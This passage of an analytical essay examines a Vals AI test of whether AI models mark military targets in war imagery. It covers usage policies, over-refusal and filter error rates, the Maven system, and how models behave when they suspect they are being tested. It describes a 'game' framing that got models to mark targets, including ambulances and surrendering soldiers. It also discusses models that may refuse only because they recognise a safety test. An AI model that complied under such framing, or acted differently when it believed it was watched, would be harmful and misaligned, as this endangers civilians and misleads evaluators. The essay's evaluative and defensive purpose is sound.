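The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, five days before Vals AI published, so much of the testing probably took place under the previous version. This makes little difference to the comparison. Anthropic announced the new version on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), writing that most changes clarified existing rules and that it had drawn on weapons misuse it had observed during the year.

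Anthropic's policy bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and bans putting weapons on drones. A separate ban on tracking people without their consent mentions battlefield management. It is debatable whether marking a single picture, with no weapon attached, counts as operating weapons software. Anthropic's reply to TechCrunch suggests that the company doesn't read its rule narrowly enough to exclude this.

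The new version also adds rules for equipment that acts on a model's output without human approval. If Claude steers a drone where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the drone must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. This resembles the version of the survey in which the model chose the next location. The rules are for lawful drones, such as those that inspect buildings, since the weapons ban already covers a drone that finds people for strikes.

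OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", explicitly including conventional weapons. They took effect on 20 November, three days after the report, but the company had dated the changes 21 October. The ban was not a response to the test, because *Usage policies* (2025), which were in force when Vals AI published, had the same wording. The weapons rule doesn't mention targeting, but choosing targets for a strike would fall under "use" on any ordinary reading, and a separate rule bans using the service for violence.

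Both companies allow exceptions for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its approval for any national security use, and even approved customers must preserve human judgement over the use of force. Neither company makes an exception for non-state users such as armed groups, who most concern Vals AI, so the written policies don't permit them to use the models to pick targets.

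The rules are therefore mostly adequate for the case Vals AI tested, but their enforcement is weak. When the report appeared, Anthropic had a written ban on targeting software and had been running classifiers against weapons development for two months. Even so, its strongest models in the test marked targets in most drone trials.

The policies differ more on training data. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI also worries that people could use a general-purpose model to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a specialised targeting system on the labels. Anthropic forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's answers without its authorisation. OpenAI's rule covers labels and rankings, but only when they are used to train models meant to replace its own. A small program that spots tanks wouldn't replace anything OpenAI sells, so OpenAI would have to rely on its weapons ban.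 Bulk labelling might at least be easier to notice than a single request, because thousands of similar combat frames from one account would be unusual.

Some of the same rules could get in the way of tests like this one. Anthropic forbids people to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. OpenAI's current list of banned uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", although it permits model evaluation and benchmarking elsewhere. Read strictly, these clauses would let a company decide who may check whether its safeguards work. The press accounts don't mention whether Vals AI had permission. A clear exemption for good-faith testers would remove the doubt and do the companies little harm, since people with bad intentions are unlikely to be guided by the policy anyway.

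### What does Vals AI want developers to do?

Jaff and Ozerov recommend that AI companies "introduce new safeguards and alignment training" for this kind of misuse. One such safeguard, a classifier outside the model, could still block a request after a user has persuaded the model to comply. Alignment training could teach the model to reconsider a harmless-looking task when casualties start to appear, a change that a filter checking one request at a time would miss.

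Training also matters more for openly published models, because their users can leave out the filter. Neither company's promise affects those models. In September, Anthropic recommended classifiers to companies that keep their models closed, but for open models it could only call for more research on safety methods. Better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI would probably push some determined users towards open models. The safeguards would still be worth having if open models perform worse, as they did in most of Anthropic's own tests.

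Jaff and Ozerov's recommendation doesn't set an acceptable any-target rate, and they invite readers to judge for themselves whether the present guardrails are appropriate. A company could easily reach a rate of zero by having its models decline every picture of a war, so the hard part is deciding how much useful work to give up.

### The case against broad blocking

Nearly every skill in the three tests has a peaceful use. Demining teams look for shells and disturbed ground in drone pictures of battlefields. Rescue crews need to know whether anyone is visible below, which is essentially the question in the survey. Game studios build battlefields and fill them with soldiers. An army that wants to obey the law has to find the ambulances and schools near a target before it can avoid them.

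For example, journalists and human rights groups used satellite pictures to show that the Minab school had long been separate from the military base. A filter that blocked any request to identify buildings around an Iranian military complex would have hindered them. It would also prevent people from using AI to check target lists for errors, a use some targeting experts have suggested.

When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more innocent requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a company receives a million pictures a day, 100 of them with requests for real targeting help. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 innocent ones.

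Applying the filter only to aerial pictures of war zones would greatly reduce the number of wrong blocks. If there were 10,000 such pictures, including all 100 dangerous ones, the same error rates would give 95 correct blocks and about 50 wrong ones. The number of wrong blocks would probably be higher, because innocent pictures in this group look more like the dangerous ones. If the filter blocked 5% of the innocent pictures, there would be about 500 wrong blocks, still a tenth of the number from the broad filter. But almost all of them would affect people such as deminers and war reporters, who have the best reasons to send such pictures.

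*ARMOR 2025*, the benchmark of military rules, gives some evidence of how often models wrongly refuse. It tested 21 older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and none of those in Vals AI's test. Each was given 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Six models refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of the questions, and the rest refused none. Overall, 33 of almost 10,900 responses were refusals, or 0.3%.

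On these figures, wrongful refusal was a small problem, and the researchers write that it was not the main failure. They add that even rare refusals can matter because they tended to be on serious questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Some refusals were clearly mistaken. Qwen 3 Next 80B, for instance, declined questions about the law of neutrality, possibly because they involved borders and sovereignty.

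The refusal rates may be higher or lower than in real use. They may be too high because the benchmark counts any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, even a garbled one. They may be too low because the researchers edited the questions to avoid violence before running the test, and because all the questions were text. A model that will discuss the rules of engagement may still decline a picture of a trench. The low rates mainly weaken the claim that models already refuse too much, but they don't show how many innocent requests a new filter for war pictures would block.

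Developers could block fewer legitimate users by letting them apply for access. Anthropic already runs programs in which cybersecurity and life science users can apply for adjusted safeguards, and a similar one could serve demining charities, rescue services and newsrooms. Armies can negotiate contracts, which weakens the objection that blocking would hinder lawful defence. Freelance reporters and small game studios would have more trouble proving who they are, and some would give up or switch to an open model.

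Before releasing such a filter, a company could test it on two sets of aerial pictures that look as similar as possible. One set would come with requests for targets, some of them presented as part of a game, and the other with questions from deminers, rescuers and reporters. Publishing both error rates would let outsiders see how many legitimate users the company turns away for each dangerous request it stops.

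## How far do the results apply to real weapons?

Jaff and Ozerov acknowledge that they did not test accuracy or legal compliance, establish how well the models would work in a deployed weapons system, or evaluate them in "real US military workflows". According to EconoTimes, they also consider general-purpose models currently impractical for live targeting, because the models answer too slowly and drones carry too little computing power to run them.

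### Which jobs does the delay rule out?

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) measured this kind of delay with a real car. General-purpose models steered a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, using pictures from its cameras. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds after its previous action to send a driving command, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 22.2 seconds.

A kamikaze drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 300 metres to its target in 15 seconds. In that time, Astra could send three commands and Fable none. Steering a drone into a moving vehicle takes many corrections every second, so both models are far too slow to do it.

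But an observer drone can wait over a village for a minute, and someone planning a strike from satellite pictures may have hours, so the delay hardly matters for Vals AI's satellite test or its survey. It matters for kamikaze drones only during the final approach, when somebody has usually already chosen the target.

Computing power is a separate obstacle. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that systems as capable as today's best models will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Even then, those systems would have to become faster and more reliable in combat. A drone can use a model in a distant data centre instead, but it then depends on a link that the enemy can jam.

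Weapons builders can also divide the work between several models or programs. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones in Ukraine that use a small vision model for split-second judgements, while other software runs in the cloud. The technology site TechSpot reports that the startup Scout AI tested a system of several models in a closed military test in California. A large model planned the mission and assigned parts of the mission to models about a tenth of its size on a ground vehicle and a drone. The system then found and destroyed a target. A company's demonstration is poor evidence of reliability, but this one shows that a large model can direct a drone even if it is too slow to steer it.

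### What does Maven do, and where does Claude come in?

The closest military counterpart to the satellite test is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven collects information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, and combines it on one display. It also works out which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target, and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures.

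Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders can now ask for a list of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. The official said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or roughly 340 a day, so Maven could apparently process many more targets than they struck.

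In both accounts, Claude mainly sorts, ranks and speeds up the paperwork, while older vision software does most of the image analysis. If that is right, the ranking half of Vals AI's satellite test resembles Claude's reported job more than the marking half does. Maven also uses far more information than one picture. Other records could reveal that a building is a school, but an outdated label, like the one reportedly behind the Minab strike, could hide it. Claude Opus 5.5's 69% rate for marking the school could therefore be higher or lower than the same model's rate inside Maven.

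In principle, people also check Maven's output. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality. Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September raised a similar concern (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

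Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial, because the only difference is often a person who tends to trust the machine. She reasons that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable to advise that person.

Whether she is right depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Suppose a system proposes 5,000 targets in a day and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, 10 wrong targets remain, which is a large improvement on having no reviewers. If they catch only 20%, 80 remain, and Khlaaf's description is close to the truth. The Pentagon has apparently never published the share of Maven's mistakes that reviewers catch, and Vals AI's tests had no reviewers.

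### How do small recognition models on drones differ?

Ukrainian developers mostly train small models on small sets of pictures, according to CSIS, so that the models run quickly on cheap chips. Steckler reports that one company's guidance module costs $300 per drone. According to Anthropic, the operator of a current Ukrainian FPV drone locks onto a target, and the onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. CSIS says such software recognises targets in combat from an average of about one kilometre away.

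Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, gives a simple example of an autonomous weapon in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. It flies to an area, checks one picture after another for a Russian tank, and attacks when it identifies one. A person launches the weapon, but nobody approves the attack on that particular tank.

| | Vals AI's tests | Maven | Recognition on Ukrainian drones |
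|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General-purpose | Computer vision combined with a general-purpose model | Small vision model for a few kinds of target |
| Input | Pictures and instructions | Pictures, radar, communications and other records | Live video |
| Time for an answer | No practical limit | Minutes | A fraction of a second |
| Who decides to strike | Nobody, since the strikes were simulated | Officers | Usually the operator who locks the target |
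| Can the model refuse? | Yes | Depends on the version supplied | No |

A small vision model in a weapon doesn't converse with its user, so it can't refuse, and nobody needs to tell it that the war is a game to get it to comply. Such a weapon has no equivalent of the safeguards that Vals AI tested, so any restraint has to come from the people who build and operate it.

Small models can also be worse at sparing people. A model trained to recognise only tanks, trucks and soldiers has no category for a surrendering soldier, so it will probably label him a soldier. Steckler writes that current vision models detect fixed categories of equipment and people reasonably well, but telling a fighter from a civilian, or a working vehicle from a wreck, takes more sophisticated models.

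In Vals AI's drone tests, general-purpose models often marked ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, even though they have learned what an ambulance is and what raised hands mean. An army might add such a model to make its targeting more careful, since that knowledge could in theory help, but these results are a warning against relying on it.

Most drones still have a person in control. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot. A month later, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself, although it relied on a map that a person had drawn. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill. Ukraine's government has not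 confirmed the claim and officially says it fields no such weapons. Even if true, the claim concerns one test rather than routine use.

### Do armies get the versions that Vals AI tested?

The results don't necessarily apply to real weapons. Anthropic introduced a separate set of models for US national security customers, Claude Gov, in June 2025, and said that they refuse less often when working with classified material. These models may still have a lot in common with Anthropic's commercial ones. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* criticizes a "lack of separation between commercial models and those deployed within military applications", which makes it hard to apply the usual controls on arms.

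Vals AI's refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models would refuse an army's requests, because an approved military customer might regard refusals as a fault and ask the supplier to remove them. Recognition errors are more likely to persist in military use, because a contract that relaxes a model's rules does not improve its ability to recognise what is in an image.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much depends on these contracts. Early in 2026 the company told the Pentagon that Claude could not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous warfare, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Dario Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to make life-or-death decisions without a person. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for any lawful military purpose.

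Sukhareva writes that the government banned Anthropic from its projects only hours before the strikes on Iran began, and that the ban evidently didn't stop the military from using Claude. By May, according to Klare, the Pentagon had barred the company from serving the military and brought in OpenAI and others to replace it.

Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers drawing up a list of targets for an officer to review, which Claude reportedly did in Maven. Dorsey objects to this gap in such red lines. OpenAI's terms leave a different gap. Transformer quotes the company as promising a human in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could weaken that promise without changing the contract.

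GovAI wants companies to consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer guardrails. Otherwise, it argues, the US military may have to choose between weaker American models and Chinese ones. A company could do this and still follow Vals AI's call for more safeguards by loosening the guardrails only for customers it has checked. The hard part would be keeping the less restricted tools from spreading beyond those customers.

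### Did the models think the pictures were real?

Most of Vals AI's drone pictures were generated, and a model that notices this may behave differently from one that believes it is looking at a battlefield. DrivingBench offers some evidence that models judge for themselves what is real. While developing that test, the researchers told some models that the car was a simulation. Some refused to drive anyway, and others began driving but then concluded from the camera pictures that the car and its surroundings were real.

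Whether GPT-6 Astra would drive the car also seemed to depend on whether it was told the car was real. In one version of the setup, the tool that supplied the camera pictures also reported that the vehicle was physical, and Astra consistently refused to drive. Yet in a separate test that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, it refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Astra's behavior was similarly inconsistent between Vals AI's drone test and Vals AI's survey.

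The comparison with a car is limited because a moving camera that responds to the model's steering gives much stronger evidence of a real world than a still picture does. The models Vals AI tested had less evidence to help them recognize a false story, which may partly explain why the game story worked so well.

If a model suspects that the people in a picture don't exist, it may mark them more readily than it would mark real people. Vals AI's rates would then be too high. The size of the error depends on how often the model has this suspicion. Let *m* be the measured rate of marking, *b* the share of trials in which the model believes the picture, *r* its rate when it believes, and *g* its rate when it thinks the task is a game. Then

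*m* = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *g*.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked a target in 36% of ordinary drone trials and 82% of game trials. If it thought the pictures came from a game in 30% of the ordinary trials without saying so, and this had the same effect as being told so, it would have marked a target in only about 16% of the trials where it believed the pictures were real. That is less than half the published figure. The same reasoning has little effect on GPT-6 Astra's result. It marked a target in 6% of ordinary trials and 92% of game trials, so it could have thought the pictures came from a game in at most about 7% of ordinary trials.

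The test may instead understate how often models would comply. Ramabadran and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. A request to mark people for attack in an artificial-looking picture is the sort of thing a safety tester would send, and a model that recognises it may refuse in order to do well on the test. If Astra spotted a test in half of its ordinary trials and refused in all of those, its compliance rate in the other half would be 12%, twice the published rate.

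Both suspicions could arise in the same model, even in the same trial, and the published rates don't show which had more effect. The satellite test is less likely to raise the first suspicion because its pictures were real, although a famous site could still make a model suspect a test. Real combat video should help too, but the published accounts describe very little of it. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted the game story even for a real video of a soldier, so real pictures don't guarantee that a model will treat the people in them as real.

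After each model answers, testers could ask it whether it thought the picture was genuine and whether it suspected a test. Its replies might be unreliable, so testers should also compare its behaviour on real and generated pictures that match as closely as possible. A developer has more reason to worry if the model still picks targets at a high rate when the pictures are real.

### Could people outside armies misuse the models?

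Anthropic's September threat report has the best public evidence on what such people already do. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or weapons software. The other two concerned buying goods for Russian customers and collecting information on a foreign weapon.

| Case | What the users worked on | How far it got |
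|---|---|---|
| Cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of kamikaze drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| User in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the software |
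| User in China, linked to military research | Software to plan attacks on radars and air defences | Twelve versions |

Only the first two resemble the people Vals AI has in mind. The Russian team said it had state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that the team was not a state body. The two Chinese users had links to the arms industry or military research.

The Russian case comes closest to the weapons in Vals AI's title. The team planned for a small language model on the drone to choose targets, including people, and to give the order to detonate with no human involved. The team also trained a separate vision model on Ukrainian combat footage to tell enemy from friend. It used Claude to write and test the code, so a Claude model that refused to mark any picture would not have stopped the project.

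As Anthropic describes them, none of the six cases involved asking Claude to mark people in drone pictures. The closest example is elsewhere in the same report. A user connected to Iran had Claude collect public information on US naval forces in the region and turn it into targeting recommendations. This is a form of target identification, but it used ship signals, photo captions and other public records. Anthropic banned the account. Someone who runs an open model at home would not appear in such a report.

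An armed group would probably gain very little from having a model mark one picture, since anyone can see a truck on a road. It would gain more if it had many pictures to mark. In Anthropic's ability tests, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a collection of simulated social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. A group with thousands of pictures and two people to look at them could save a similar amount of work, though it would also have to deal with the model's mistakes.

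A group that gets targeting help from an AI model still needs drones, explosives and people who can use them. Anthropic expects shortages of materials to hold back many small groups, and says the users in its weapons development cases already had expertise and hardware. Targeting help is therefore most dangerous when it goes to groups that can already attack but have few analysts.

Vals AI's separate concern is that models could label footage to train other targeting systems. This would avoid the problems of delay and onboard computing. There is demand for such training material. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence intends to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war.

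### What would a stronger test add?

The most useful addition to the test would be a human baseline. Trained analysts would mark the same pictures under the same instructions, with one group working quickly and another with no time limit. GovAI makes a related recommendation that the Pentagon test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making under harsh real-world conditions.

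The test should also measure accuracy for each kind of target, and detecting small differences takes many pictures. A tester would need about 435 independent pictures per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that wrongly marks 5% of civilians from one that wrongly marks 10%. Repeated views of the same village or school would count as fewer independent pictures, so adding sites would help more than running more trials.

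A further experiment could include the human reviewers that Maven is supposed to have. Testers would give analysts a model's marks, some of them wrong, and measure how many mistakes the analysts caught with ten seconds, one minute or five minutes for each mark. Comparing them with analysts who worked without the model would show whether it made analysts more or less accurate. This experiment would cost much more than sending pictures to 14 models, but it would provide data on the disagreement between Khlaaf and those who trust human review.

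Other researchers also need the data. Ramabadran and colleagues released their software, instructions, course map and driving records, so anyone with a suitable car can try to repeat their test. Releasing everything would be riskier for a targeting test, because instructions that reliably get a model to pick targets are useful to people who would misuse them. Vals AI could publish the result of every trial and the correct answers for the pictures, and share the exact instructions only with researchers it has vetted.

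DrivingBench is open, but it gave each model only one independent trial, with up to three attempts in the same conversation, so its ranking could easily change on a second run. The larger differences in Vals AI's test are less likely to change, but they still come from one team's scenes, instructions and scoring. A second team should build its own battlefield, choose its own sites and write its own instructions before looking at any results. It should also record the exact version and date of each model, because the developers have promised changes and an improved model could otherwise be mistaken for a failure to repeat the original finding.
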